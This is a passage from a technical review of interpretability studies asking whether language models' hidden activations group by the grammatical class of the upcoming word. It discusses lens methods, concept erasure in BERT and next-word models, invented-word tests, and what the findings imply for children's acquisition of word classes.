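Their first measure was mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is hard to calculate for vectors of 512 numbers, so they sorted 5 million vectors into 10,000 clusters with k-means and used only each vector's cluster label. In the next-word model, the clusters carried less information about the current word and more about the next word with each layer. In the model that filled in masked words, information about the current word fell at first but recovered in the top two layers. The two models had the same design and training text, so the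 difference must come from the task.

Voita and colleagues also took 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 common words and compared each occurrence with its nearest neighbours. In the next-word model, neighbours in higher layers were less likely to share the previous word and more likely to share the next one.

One of the properties studied is close to a label for the next word. In combinatory categorial grammar, each word has a tag for the kinds of phrase it combines with on its left and right. "Is" has different tags in "is a doctor", "is old" and "is running" because different kinds of phrase follow it. In the next-word model, the left-hand part of the tag became more important in the lower layers and then less important, while the right-hand part grew in importance.

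The neighbours seem to have been other occurrences of the same word. If so, a shared current word can't explain the result. The German novel study lacked this control. But Voita and colleagues didn't exclude neighbours with the same *next* word, so the growth might come from pairs such as two occurrences of "is a". The tag also describes the next phrase, not the next word. In "is very old", the tag on "is" indicates an adjective phrase, but the next word is an adverb.

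### How early the change happens

In larger models, much of the change from input-like to output-like vectors happens in the first block. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) fitted linear maps from each layer's vectors to the model's input vectors and to its final vectors, then calculated how far each map rotates a typical direction. In GPT-2 large, the first block increased the rotation to the input vectors from 0 to 56 degrees and reduced the rotation to the final vectors from 71 to 46 degrees.

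A tiny part of the model can produce a similar turn. Chang and Bergen searched for small sets of weights that could, with all other weights set to zero, reproduce bigram predictions, which depend only on the current word. In Pythia 1B, a set with 0.17 percent of the weights outside the word tables gave penalties that had a correlation of 0.96 with those of real bigram predictions. The first block's feedforward layer held more of these weights than any other layer. Removing the set from the full model badly damaged it, while removing the same number of random weights had almost no effect.

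However, the search is a kind of training. It also found such sets of weights in models with random weights, especially when those models were given trained word embeddings, though the match was usually worse. The damage from removing the weights is therefore better evidence than the search that the trained model uses them.

If the first block mostly adds bigram information, any grouping by the next word's class in layer 1 could disappear when we compare only contexts with the same current word.

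The angles also don't show that contexts have regrouped, because a pure rotation leaves all distances unchanged. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) instead measured how well a token's nearest neighbours in one layer predict its neighbours in another. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, the first layer's neighbourhoods faded gradually. They also say that the last layer encodes the upcoming token rather than the current one, but this is their interpretation, since they labelled tokens only by the current word's class.

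Information about the current word remains even near the output. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) studied layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites each vector as a few active features out of about 131,000. Linear probes on these features identified the current word's class well for most classes. Some of this information may be the same information that predicts the next word, because a vector that strongly predicts a noun probably belongs to a word that nouns often follow, such as a determiner.

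A word's class can also be readable from activations without having much influence on the distances between them. In the six models studied in *Everyone Was Right*, the individual word accounted for 66 to 85 percent of the variation among averages for words such as "walk", which can belong to several classes, while the word's class accounted for only 4 to 8 percent. These figures, too, are for the current word rather than the next one.

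### Reading a middle layer as a prediction

Researchers can also convert a middle layer's vector into word probabilities. This is possible because each block adds an update to the vector it receives:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the vector entering block l and Fₗ(hₗ) is the update. The final vector is therefore hₗ plus all later updates. The *logit lens*, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves out those updates and applies the model's final steps straight away:

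LogitLens(hₗ) = W · norm(hₗ)

W is the final table of weights and norm is the model's last rescaling step. Applying softmax to the result gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining blocks.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top predicted word was often the current word in more than half of the layers. One reason is that layers can represent the same information in different directions, while W fits only the last layer.

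Their *tuned lens* first translates the vector with a table Aₗ and a constant bₗ, both learned separately for each layer:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

They trained these translations to match the model's own final predictions rather than the actual next words, so that training would not push the lens to learn more about the text than the model had. The tuned lens's predictions were consistently more accurate than the logit lens's.

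Neither lens measures grouping because, like a probe, a lens may predict well from a few directions while most of the distance between vectors depends on something else. A lens also reads only one position, although later blocks can still collect information from earlier words. The constant bₗ can also make a tuned lens favour common words even when the vector contains little useful information.

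In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to examine whether hidden layers represent future words as words or as something else, such as syntactic categories. For 2,398 sentence openings, they calculated the share of each layer's top ten guesses that were English words. In Pythia-160M, the share was very low at first and levelled off around layer 10 of 13. In GPT-2, it was fairly high throughout, apart from a drop just before the last layer.

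This score can't detect categories, because "the, a, its" and "the, run, blue" both count as three words. The guesses themselves are more informative. After an opening that ends "was suffering from the effects of", GPT-2's top ten guesses included four determiners or possessives at layer 1 and seven at layer 9. That could be an early sign of word class, but determiners and possessives are also very common words. Pythia's guesses at layer 2 were mostly strings of brackets and other symbols. The logit lens may simply not suit Pythia's early layers, because the model has separate tables for input and output words. A tuned lens would be a better test.

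### Which words appear early

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to find the layer at which a model's final predicted word first ranks highest. They tested GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on openings from Wikipedia and grouped the results by the predicted word's class.

In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners first became the top guess around layer 5 on average. Prepositions and punctuation were also early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives first became the top guess closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the top guess was almost twice as likely to match the final guess when the final guess was a determiner, preposition or punctuation mark.

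This doesn't show that the model settles on a determiner by layer 5. An early layer that ranked "the" first in every context would match the final prediction whenever that was "the", and would always be wrong about "door". The early layers do behave somewhat like this. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top guesses at layer 1 were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80 percent of those early guesses.

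Gupta and colleagues checked whether the lens itself caused this preference. They trained new lenses in which the most frequent token had a thousand times less influence, and that token still dominated the early guesses. The preference therefore seems to come from the model's vectors, but this doesn't make the guesses any less constant. It would also help to know how often layer 5 favours a determiner when the final prediction is a noun.

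The study also tracks exact words. Before "door" becomes the top guess at layer 20, the leading guesses might already be other nouns, or they might be a mix of word classes. The average layer for nouns would be the same either way.

### Forecasts beyond the next word

A vector can contain information about words after the next one, which complicates any grouping by the next word's class. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied the choice between "a" and "an". To continue "she ate" with "an apple", a model must choose "an" before it has produced "apple".

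Kim and Lee tested small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the vector just before an article to the final vector at the article, which the model uses to predict the next word. They converted the map's output into word guesses. In late layers, the top five guesses included the word after the article up to about 90 percent of the time. The same method did much worse at randomly chosen positions. Kim and Lee kept only cases where the model's top predictions for both the article and the word after it were correct, so the figure would be lower in ordinary text.

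They also tested whether the model uses this forecast. In the models' input vectors, they found a direction that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from those beginning with a consonant sound. It worked for most words whose first letter doesn't match their first sound, such as "hour" and "university". They translated this direction back to the position before the article and set the vector's value along it to the average for the other article. In the best layers, this reversed 84 to 90 percent of the choices between "a" and "an".

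Contexts that precede a determiner can therefore differ according to the word after the determiner. In this case, the difference also does not follow word-class boundaries. A loose group of determiner contexts in a late layer might therefore reflect predictions of that later word rather than a poor representation of the next word's class.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, compared hidden states with attention values, the vectors that each token makes available to later positions. A probe predicted the next token 15 to 20 percentage points more accurately from hidden states than from attention values averaged over a passage. This supports looking for information about the next word in the hidden states. But averaging also blurs the last few words, which usually matter most for predicting the next one.

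For tokens further ahead, weighted averages of attention values worked better than the last hidden vector, but Zhang and colleagues took the weights from the later position, which gave this method information that the hidden vector lacked. Their result is compatible with Kim and Lee's. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows, so a forecast of that word is useful there. Elsewhere, including a forecast in the same hidden vector may be less useful.

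### How the grouping grows during training

Experiments with small artificial languages suggest that networks learn broad categories before exact words. In the simplest language used by Zhao and colleagues, a context consists of a unique number, a shade and a shape. If the shade is "dark red" and the shape is "small circle", the answer is "red circle". There are 800 contexts and eight answers. After 30 passes through the data, contexts had similar vectors if their answers shared a colour or a shape. After 10,000 passes, they grouped mainly by exact answer.

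Zhao and colleagues still found the early pattern after leaving out pairs of contexts with the same answer, so shared answers didn't cause it. In trained networks, grouping by exact answer was generally strongest near the output, while grouping by colour and shape could remain visible in earlier layers. Groups may therefore go from broad to narrow across layers as well as during training. But contexts that share a colour often contain the same words for it, such as "dark red", which could explain much of the similarity in early layers.

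*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes a language with four main categories, each divided into smaller ones. Words from category M predict words from N, which predict P, which predict Q. According to the paper's subtitle, transformers generalize from the most abstract patterns. But because each category predicts a different next category, grouping activations by the current word's category would look the same as grouping them by the next word's.

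In real text, the share of variation that Abrahao linked to the next token's category peaked within Pythia's first thousand training steps. Chang and Bergen found that Pythia 1B's predictions most resembled bigram predictions at roughly that stage, so some of the early grouping by category could come from activations that share the same current word.

The bigram weights reproduced bigram predictions best around step 4,000, over 2,000 steps after the full model had resembled those predictions most. With 500,000 weights, the correlation was 0.95 at step 4,000 and 0.92 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model partly reuses these weights for more precise predictions. If so, early grouping by class may later become mixed with other information rather than simply disappear.

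### Is the class settled before the word?

A large model could plausibly determine the next word's class before the word itself, but nobody has shown this. Experiments with artificial languages support this order, but the studies of large models don't separate word class from frequency or shared words.

A tuned lens could provide a first test. For each layer, a researcher would add up the probabilities of all nouns, all verbs and so on, then find the layer from which the leading class no longer changes. It wouldn't be enough to find that the class settles before the exact word, because a class is easier to predict. Even a wrong word can belong to the right class.

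The comparison therefore needs random classes, made by swapping words of similar frequency between the real classes. In this invented example, the context is "she opened the" and the final prediction is "door".

| Layer | "door" | All nouns | Random class containing "door" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

At layer 15, nouns already have most of the probability, although "door" is unlikely. The random class gains little probability until "door" becomes more likely. If many contexts followed this pattern, it would be good evidence that the model's predictions settle on a word class before a specific word. If the two classes rose together, word class would appear to come first only because it combines the probabilities of many words.

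To find out whether the vectors also group this way, a researcher would have to measure the distances between them in every layer, leaving out pairs with the same next word. The contexts compared could all end in "to", for example. If contexts before verbs separated from contexts before nouns at layer 10, and contexts before "leave" separated from those before "stay" only at layer 20, the vectors would also group by word class before they grouped by specific word. Pythia suits both tests because its published snapshots would let a researcher repeat them throughout training.

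## Whether the network has a category or only similar predictions

Even after a study rules out shared words, repeated next words and leaked labels, two different kinds of network could produce activation vectors that cluster by the class of the next word. One kind computes from the context that a noun comes next and uses that to predict the word. The other has learned separately, for "dog", "cake" and every other noun, which contexts each word fits. Its vectors would cluster too, because nouns fit similar contexts.

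To decide between them, it helps to separate three claims that a cluster plot can easily blur.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The vectors cluster by the class of the coming word | Class separation that survives the baselines and controls for shared words and word identity |
| The network uses the class when it predicts | Erasing or changing the class information alters the predictions, and an equally large random change doesn't |
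| The class is abstract | A new word, met in one or two contexts, behaves like other members of its class in contexts with different words |

### Erasing word class from BERT

If a direction d in the space of activation vectors separates nouns from other words, and d has length 1, a researcher can erase it by replacing each vector h with

h′ = h − (h · d) d

Removing the component along d = (1, 0) turns both (1, 0.3) and (−1, 0.3) into (0, 0.3), so no later step can treat them differently. If the network relied on the difference, its predictions should get worse.

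In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes to read word class from BERT's vectors. They erased the directions the probes relied on, then repeated the process until new probes did hardly better than always guessing the most common class. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

One version of the experiment masked each word and used its class as the label. This is close to labeling by the next word's class, except that BERT also reads the words after the masked one. BERT originally guessed 57.0 percent of the masked words correctly. Erasing 12 broad word classes reduced this to 33.3 percent, while erasing random directions reduced it only to 54.6 percent.

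The same study shows why a probe can't replace such a test. Probes identified whether a word ended a phrase with 83 percent accuracy, yet erasing that information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy only from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for the random control.

Word class mattered far more for some classes than for others:

| Class of the hidden word | Before | Random directions erased | Word class erased |
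|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78% | 73% | 4% |
| Determiner | 82% | 84% | 17% |
| Verb | 47% | 45% | 35% |
| Noun | 43% | 39% | 34% |

For conjunctions, the class is hard to separate from the word. "And" is often the right guess for a missing conjunction, so erasing the class also erases most of what identifies the word. But if BERT had lost only the word's identity, it should have predicted other conjunctions, and often it didn't. In one example, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate". Across the gaps for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the class was erased and 3,982 times after.

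The evidence for nouns is much weaker. When Elazar and colleagues erased only the distinction between nouns and everything else, overall accuracy fell to 55.8 percent, barely below the random controls. Perhaps BERT doesn't need to classify the next word as a noun before predicting it. After "she drank the", words such as "water" and "tea" fit the meaning and happen to be nouns, so the network could make similar predictions without having a separate noun category.

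### How large is the effect?

Later work found that the original method erased too much, removing 240 of BERT's 768 directions to get rid of 12 classes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that erase less. Mean projection erases one direction per class, running from the average vector of all the other words to the average vector of that class. LEACE changes the vectors as little as possible while making all the class averages equal.

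| Method, hidden words | Word class erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, repeated | 33.3% | 54.3% |
| Mean projection | 48.6% | 56.9% |
| LEACE | 50.4% | 56.7% |

After mean projection, a probe had 26 percent accuracy, and after the original method it had 28 percent. Always guessing the most common class gives 32 percent, so both methods had removed what a linear probe could find. The original method probably did more damage because it also erased other things. Mean projection caused a loss of 7 to 8 points, far more than the random control did. The results therefore still support the claim that BERT uses word class, but the effect is about a third of the size first reported.

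Supplying the correct class again after the removal raised accuracy to about 65 percent with all three methods. Researchers use this step to check that they removed the class information and little else. The check is inconclusive here because the label gives BERT the class of a word hidden from it, which is more information than it had before the removal.

A more basic limitation is that these removals took place just before BERT's output table, where the softmax formula implies that information about the coming word's class will almost certainly matter. An effect in an earlier layer would be better evidence that the network uses classes to arrive at a word. Elazar and colleagues did find such effects when the words were hidden, strongest around layer 3 and at layer 12, the last. But the location may depend on the method. With the words visible, *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues,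 2023) reports the largest effect at layer 11 using its own method and at layer 6 using the older one.

### Erasing word class from next-word predictors

*LEACE* also tested models that predict the next word. The method relies on a theorem that a linear probe can learn nothing about a label from the vectors if and only if every class has the same average vector. For 18 classes, removing 17 directions is enough. Since this does little other damage, the researchers could erase word class from the input of every block, one after another, in LLaMA and Pythia models. The table gives the average penalty in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

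| Model | Nothing erased | Random directions | Word class | Guessing from token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Erasing word class made every model's predictions much worse, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. After word class was erased, Pythia 12B predicted worse than a program that ignores context.

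These increases are too large to come only from losing information about the next word's class. A word's class, one of 17, carries at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1, bits of information. An English word and its space take up roughly six bytes, so removing only this information would increase a model's loss by at most about 0.7 bits per byte, compared with the increase of 1.04 for LLaMA 7B.

The likely reason is that the labels apparently gave the class of the word being read. Removing that information at every position and in every block leaves the model without the classes of all the words so far. A model that lacks the information that "the" is a determiner will predict the next word badly, whether or not it has a category for the next word. The experiment is strong evidence that these models use word class, but it concerns the current word. Repeating it with labels for the next word would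 be straightforward.

All these methods can also miss a difference between classes that the network could use. If half the noun contexts lie at −1 on some line and half at 1, while verb contexts lie at 0, both classes average 0, so LEACE would not change them. A later layer could still separate them. A small effect after removal is therefore weaker evidence than a large one.

### Do any neurons promote a whole word class?

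An alternative to erasing directions is to look for the parts of a network that make it more likely to predict words of a particular class. The hidden units of a transformer's feedforward layers, usually called neurons, are natural candidates. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activation vector, in proportion to how active it is, so a single neuron could make many nouns more likely at once.

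Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, searched Llama-3-8B for neurons linked to particular word classes. They took sentence openings from the British National Corpus and kept those where the original next word and ten continuations written by another language model all agreed on the next word's class. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the prediction and selected those that were influential unusually often before nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Switching off 1.1 percent of the neurons, chosen this way, changed the class of the predicted word in 41.2 percent of cases, compared with 3.6 percent for randomly chosen neurons.

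That is a large difference, but random neurons are a weak control. The selected neurons were chosen partly because they strongly influence predictions, and disabling any set of influential neurons might disrupt the word class along with everything else. A fairer control would use neurons that are equally influential but show no preference for a class. It would also help to know whether disabling the "noun" neurons mainly impairs predictions of nouns or impairs predictions of all four classes equally.

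The researchers also trained a classifier to identify the next word's class from the list of most influential neurons. But they had calculated each neuron's influence from the model's output, so the list already contained information about the answer.

More precise searches have found narrower groups. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used ten million pieces of text to look for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions. They ran three tests on each group. The prediction had to change when they switched off the group, and also when they switched off nearly all the neurons in the same layers, including the group. It had to stay the same when they kept the group on and switched off nearly all the other neurons in those layers.

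One group of six neurons makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". With these neurons on, the model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential". With them off, its top prediction was "crucial". Both words are adjectives, but only "essential" starts with a vowel. A second group, of nine neurons, determines whether the model predicts "is" or "are" after "there". None of the groups the paper gives as examples makes nouns or verbs in general more likely.

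This doesn't rule out such a group. The search allowed at most 128 neurons per group, and the groups explained part of the prediction for only about 10 percent of new texts. The six neurons are also redundant, so removing any one of them has almost no effect. If a model spreads the information that a noun is coming over thousands of neurons, as the 1.1 percent in the earlier study would suggest, a search for small groups will miss it.

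Sparse-autoencoder features have not supplied the missing evidence either. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers interpret a feature partly by listing the tokens it makes more or less likely. In its example, the two strongest features at the word "growing" capture the "-ing" form of "grow", which is much narrower than a word class. A short list of favoured tokens also couldn't show that a feature promotes nouns in general. To test that, researchers would compare the total probability of all the nouns in the vocabulary with the feature on and off, much as *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* adds up the probability of all the words in an artificial category.

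### Why "zog" is a limited test

The usual test for the third claim uses invented words, because an abstract category can cover a noun that nobody has used before, while a list of known nouns can't.

In the earliest example, Elman put the word "zog" wherever "man" could occur in 10,000 new sentences and ran them through the frozen network once. "Zog" took the place of "man" in his tree, near "boy" and "woman". The input weights for "zog" probably still had their random starting values, so only the preceding words could have put it there. The network detected a position where a human noun belongs, and the comparison with untrained networks showed that this may require less learning than it seems.

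The network could take "zog" as input, but it learned to give the word almost no probability as output in any context, because the correct value for its output digit was always 0 during training. Elman also reported only the hidden activations for "zog", not what the network predicted after it. If the network had predicted verbs, as it did after "man", then "zog" would have had some of the same effect on predictions as a noun, as well as hidden activations close to those of nouns.

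### Teaching BERT a new word

Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, tested how BERT-large predicts new words. They gave it two, each in a single sentence that makes the word's class clear, such as "A blick needs two people" for a noun and "She dax at the group" for a verb. They trained only the vectors of these two words. They then checked which of the two BERT gave a higher probability in gaps such as "The colonel ___ us to a hotel".

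This is closely related to clustering by the coming word. BERT uses the same table of vectors to read words and to predict them, and a word's score in a gap is essentially the dot product of its vector with the activation vector there. Suppose two noun gaps have the activation vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), a verb gap has (−1, 0.5), and training sets the vector of "blick" to (1, 0.5). The score of "blick" is then 0.75 in the second noun gap and −0.75 in the verb gap. BERT can predict "blick" in new noun contexts only because the activation vectors there have something in common with those in the training contexts. BERT had never seen "blick" before this training, so the grouping can't depend on the word's history.

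The correct word ranked higher in 67 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the pair of classes, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Nouns and verbs were the easiest pair to tell apart, and nouns and adverbs were the hardest. But learning was slow, taking an average of 51 passes over the two sentences, with large adjustments each time.

Kim and Smolensky point out that a model's success on their test doesn't prove it has an abstract category of noun. The vector for the made-up word "blick" might be close to that of one familiar noun, say "dog", so that the model treats the two words alike. They suggested checking whether vectors throughout a whole region of the space work equally well.

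Misra and Kim (2023) made that check in *Abstraction via exemplars?* and found that the new words' vectors moved towards those of known members of the class during training. They then created new words without training. They reduced the vectors of known words to two dimensions and picked random points in the area occupied by each class. They converted these points back into full vectors and used them as the new words.

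| Pair of classes | One training sentence each (Kim and Smolensky) | Random points from class regions (Misra and Kim) |
|---|---|---|
| Noun, verb | 88% | 81% |
| Noun, adjective | 83% | 80% |
| Verb, adjective | 87% | 70% |
| Verb, adverb | 79% | 87% |
| Noun, adverb | 67% | 89% |
| Adjective, adverb | 71% | 93% |

Copying a single word can't explain the right-hand column, because each point was drawn at random. Something about the whole noun region makes a word behave like a noun. Misra and Kim see this as a middle position, in which the network builds the category by compressing many examples. This would be hard to distinguish from copying many nearby nouns at once, and in a network the two may be the same thing.

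Studies of this kind now routinely require that a model treat an invented verb as a verb. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) taught models the invented verb "pilked" to study finer points of grammar, and kept the version of the word's vector that the model most clearly treated as a verb. That choice makes sense for the paper's purpose, but it shows the best case rather than how reliably models learn the class.

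### Where the generalization stops

Knowing that a word is a verb involves more than predicting where it can appear. Someone who hears "it blorked that" can form "that was blorked by it" without knowing what blorking is. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (Wilson and Frank, 2026) tested whether BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and three other models can do the same. The researchers trained the models on active sentences with "blorked", then checked whether they put the subjects and objects in the right places in passive ones.

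In the first experiment, the made-up verb "blork" took white things as subjects and red things as objects, a pattern that matches no English verb. All the models did worse on passive sentences than on active ones, while 40 human participants showed no reliable difference. The result was the same when the subjects were buildings and the objects were vehicles, roughly the pattern of "house" or "shelter". Models succeeded only when the subjects were people and the objects were drinks, and even then only some did, including BERT and Llama. Wilson and Frank conclude that these models generalize by treating the new verb like known ones such as "drink" and "sip".

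The experiment tests whether a model links subjects and objects across the two sentence types, which is more specific than word class. A model could fail this test and still treat "blorked" as a verb in every other respect. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, with at most 2.8 billion weights. But the pattern fits the results for nouns in BERT, which seemed to depend largely on particular words and their meanings.

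### Categories that don't exist

Even a very accurate probe can confirm a category that nobody believes exists. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) collected 100 English sentences for each of five sentence patterns, such as passives and sentences with a noun phrase as object. They represented each sentence by its average vector from the last two layers of Pythia 1.4B. Probes told the real patterns apart with f-scores of 0.88 to 0.93. The f-score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of a probe's picks that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

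They then used k-means to split the sentences of a single pattern into two groups, and trained a probe to tell the groups apart. The f-score was 0.94 for sentences with a noun phrase as object and 0.96 to 0.99 for other patterns, except the passives, which didn't split at all in this version of the test. Subtracting the vector of the same sentence with its words shuffled, to reduce the influence of vocabulary, made little difference. But the groups had no grammatical meaning that the researchers could find. For example, "He bought a gatehouse" and "He bought a postcard" were in different groups.

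Dunn and Eida's experiment can't show that the model has learned constructions that people don't have, as they conclude, because the labels came from the same vectors the probe took as input. K-means with two clusters always divides the space with a flat boundary, which is the kind of boundary a linear probe learns. A probe would succeed even on the evenly spaced grid of 40 contexts described earlier, because k-means would cut the grid in half and the probe could learn where the cut is. It is not surprising that the invented groups scored higher than the real patterns, since k-means fits its split to the vectors.

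Studies of word class are safer in this respect when their labels come from a tagger, which assigns them without using the network. Vectors that match these labels on new text contain information about word class. The risk returns when researchers cluster first and look for a grammatical description afterwards, as with the mixed groups in the Wikipedia study, because some description will usually fit if there are enough clusters and enough grammatical terms to choose from.

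Independent labels don't show that the network itself divides contexts by word class, because the same vectors may separate just as well by topic, by position in the sentence or by the first sound of the next word. To show that word class is special, a study would have to compare it with these alternatives, either by erasing each in turn or by checking which grouping new words fit. After "an", at least, the six neurons in Llama group words by sound, putting "apple", "old" and "extremely" together even though they are a noun, an adjective and an adverb.

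## What the result says about how people acquire word classes

Children learn to use nouns and verbs differently without being told which words are which. Surendra and colleagues present their German network as evidence about how this happens, and they describe two opposing schools of linguistics. In their account, Noam Chomsky's theory of universal grammar holds that children hear too little language to learn it from experience alone, so they must have an innate faculty that already distinguishes nouns from verbs. Usage-based linguistics holds that grammar develops from language use and that general mental abilities are enough to acquire it.

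### What the two sides claim

Researchers who defend innate knowledge give learning a larger role than this summary suggests. Lidz and Gagliardi (2015) describe universal grammar as knowledge that specifies a space of possible grammars, from which the child selects using experience. Pearl, in *Theory and predictions for the development of morphology and syntax*, treats universal grammar as a proposal about the internal bias that lets children learn so much from the data they get. Berwick (2011) accepts that children acquire some knowledge by generalizing from what they hear, but asks how limited experience could give them all the knowledge they end up with.

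Linguists also disagree about what universal grammar contains. Some think it includes many principles and categories, while others think it is a single operation that combines two elements into a larger unit. Someone who holds the second view could accept that children learn the categories noun and verb entirely from speech.

A child born with the category "noun" would still have to learn that "dog" belongs to it. Redington, Chater and Finch (1998) point out in *Distributional Information* that there are more than a million ways to sort just 20 words into two categories. The psychologist Steven Pinker proposed in 1984 that children start from meaning, treating words for objects as nouns and words for actions as verbs.

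Mintz (2003), in *Frequent frames as a cue for grammatical categories in child directed speech*, lists some difficulties with this idea. For example, "know" is a verb but not an action, and "justice" is a noun but not a physical object. In Pinker's theory, children can classify such words later, by noticing that they occur in the same positions as words they have already classified. Both sides therefore think children use word order, but they disagree about whether children can use it from the start and what else children need.

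On the usage-based side, Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014), in *Child language acquisition*, reviewed proposals for innate knowledge in five areas, including the identification of word classes, and concluded that universal grammar doesn't help. The sorting problem gives some support to this conclusion, because if a child can already tell from speech which words behave alike, an innate label adds little unless it brings further knowledge, such as what kinds of phrase a verb can combine with.

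### The argument from a network to a child

Surendra and colleagues' argument has three steps:

1. A network without built-in word classes formed them by learning to predict words.
2. Word classes therefore don't have to be innate for a learner to acquire language efficiently.
3. The human brain also predicts upcoming words, so word classes may arise there in the same way.

The first step is weaker than it sounds, even apart from the missing controls. If the network's ready-made spaCy vectors reflect how people use words in other texts, then the network also learned indirectly from those texts. A child who started with such vectors would already have a good idea of which words people use alike. Elman's network didn't start with ready-made vectors, but its language had only 29 words. The Wikipedia network learned its own word vectors, but its training text contained word-class placeholders.

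If a better experiment closed these gaps, it would be a possibility proof: by producing one learner that found word classes in text without having them from birth, it would refute the claim that no learner could. But it wouldn't show that children lack innate word classes, because an ability that one system learns can be innate in another. Foals, for example, walk within hours of birth, even though a robot can learn to walk by trial and error.

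A possibility proof also depends on what the learner started with. The German network had a text already divided into words, an exact record of the last nine words and a correction after every prediction. A child has to find the words in a stream of sound. Redington and colleagues add that the ability to learn from word order could itself be innate, and might be specific to language. They consider their results compatible with any position between the two extremes.

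The second step also includes the word "efficiently", so the amount of training text matters. It concerns only word classes, which leaves open whether children need innate knowledge for other parts of grammar. Surendra and colleagues end their paper more cautiously, saying that language acquisition relies on both innate mechanisms and statistical learning.

### How much language, and what kind

Redington and colleagues estimate a child's input from a study in which mothers spoke an average of 69.2 words per minute during free play. One hour of play a day would give about 1.5 million words a year. They call this a conservative minimum, and children also overhear much speech that isn't addressed to them.

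In less than ten hours of play at that rate, a child would hear as many words as the German novel contains. The comparison makes the network look more efficient than it was, because it leaves out the text used to train the spaCy vectors. The network also went through its training chapters a hundred times, whereas children don't hear the same conversation that often.

A child who played for an hour a day would need almost 70 years to hear as much language as the 103 million tokens in WikiText-103. Immertreu and colleagues describe their network's learning as strikingly efficient because most of the improvement came in the first of ten passes through this text, and they compare it with children's ability to generalize from limited input. But even that first pass gave the network far more language than a small child hears in play. McClelland and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-3, a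 large language model from 2020 that was trained on far more text than anyone could process in a lifetime.

Children also learn from a different kind of language. The novel is made up of emails between adults, and Wikipedia is made up of encyclopedia articles. A child hears speech, often about things in view, with pauses and intonation that give clues to how the words group into phrases. Stress can help too, since two-syllable English nouns tend to be stressed on the first syllable and verbs on the second. Children get fewer words than most language models but more kinds of evidence. A network that succeeds on text alone shows that word order can be enough under some conditions, but it doesn't show that children rely on it.

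A closer test would be to train a next-word network on one or two million words of speech to children, starting from arbitrary word codes, and then measure whether its activation vectors group by the class of the next word, with the controls for shared words and word identity. The network would also have to do better than simple word counts, which already reveal a good deal about word classes in this kind of speech.

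### What word order in speech to children reveals

Redington and colleagues used 2.5 million words of adult speech from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations recorded mostly in North American homes with children present. For each of the 1,000 most frequent words, they counted how often each of the 150 most frequent words appeared in each of the four positions one or two places before or after it, which gave 600 numbers per word. They used these numbers to build a tree of similar words, much as Elman had done with activation vectors, and cut it into groups.

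They scored the groups on accuracy and completeness. *Accuracy* is the share of word pairs within the groups that belong to the same class. *Completeness* is the share of all pairs from the same class that ended up in the same group. For comparison, they shuffled the words among groups of the same sizes.

| Amount of speech | Accuracy | Shuffled | Completeness | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 words | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
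| 500,000 words | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 1 million words | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 2.5 million words | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

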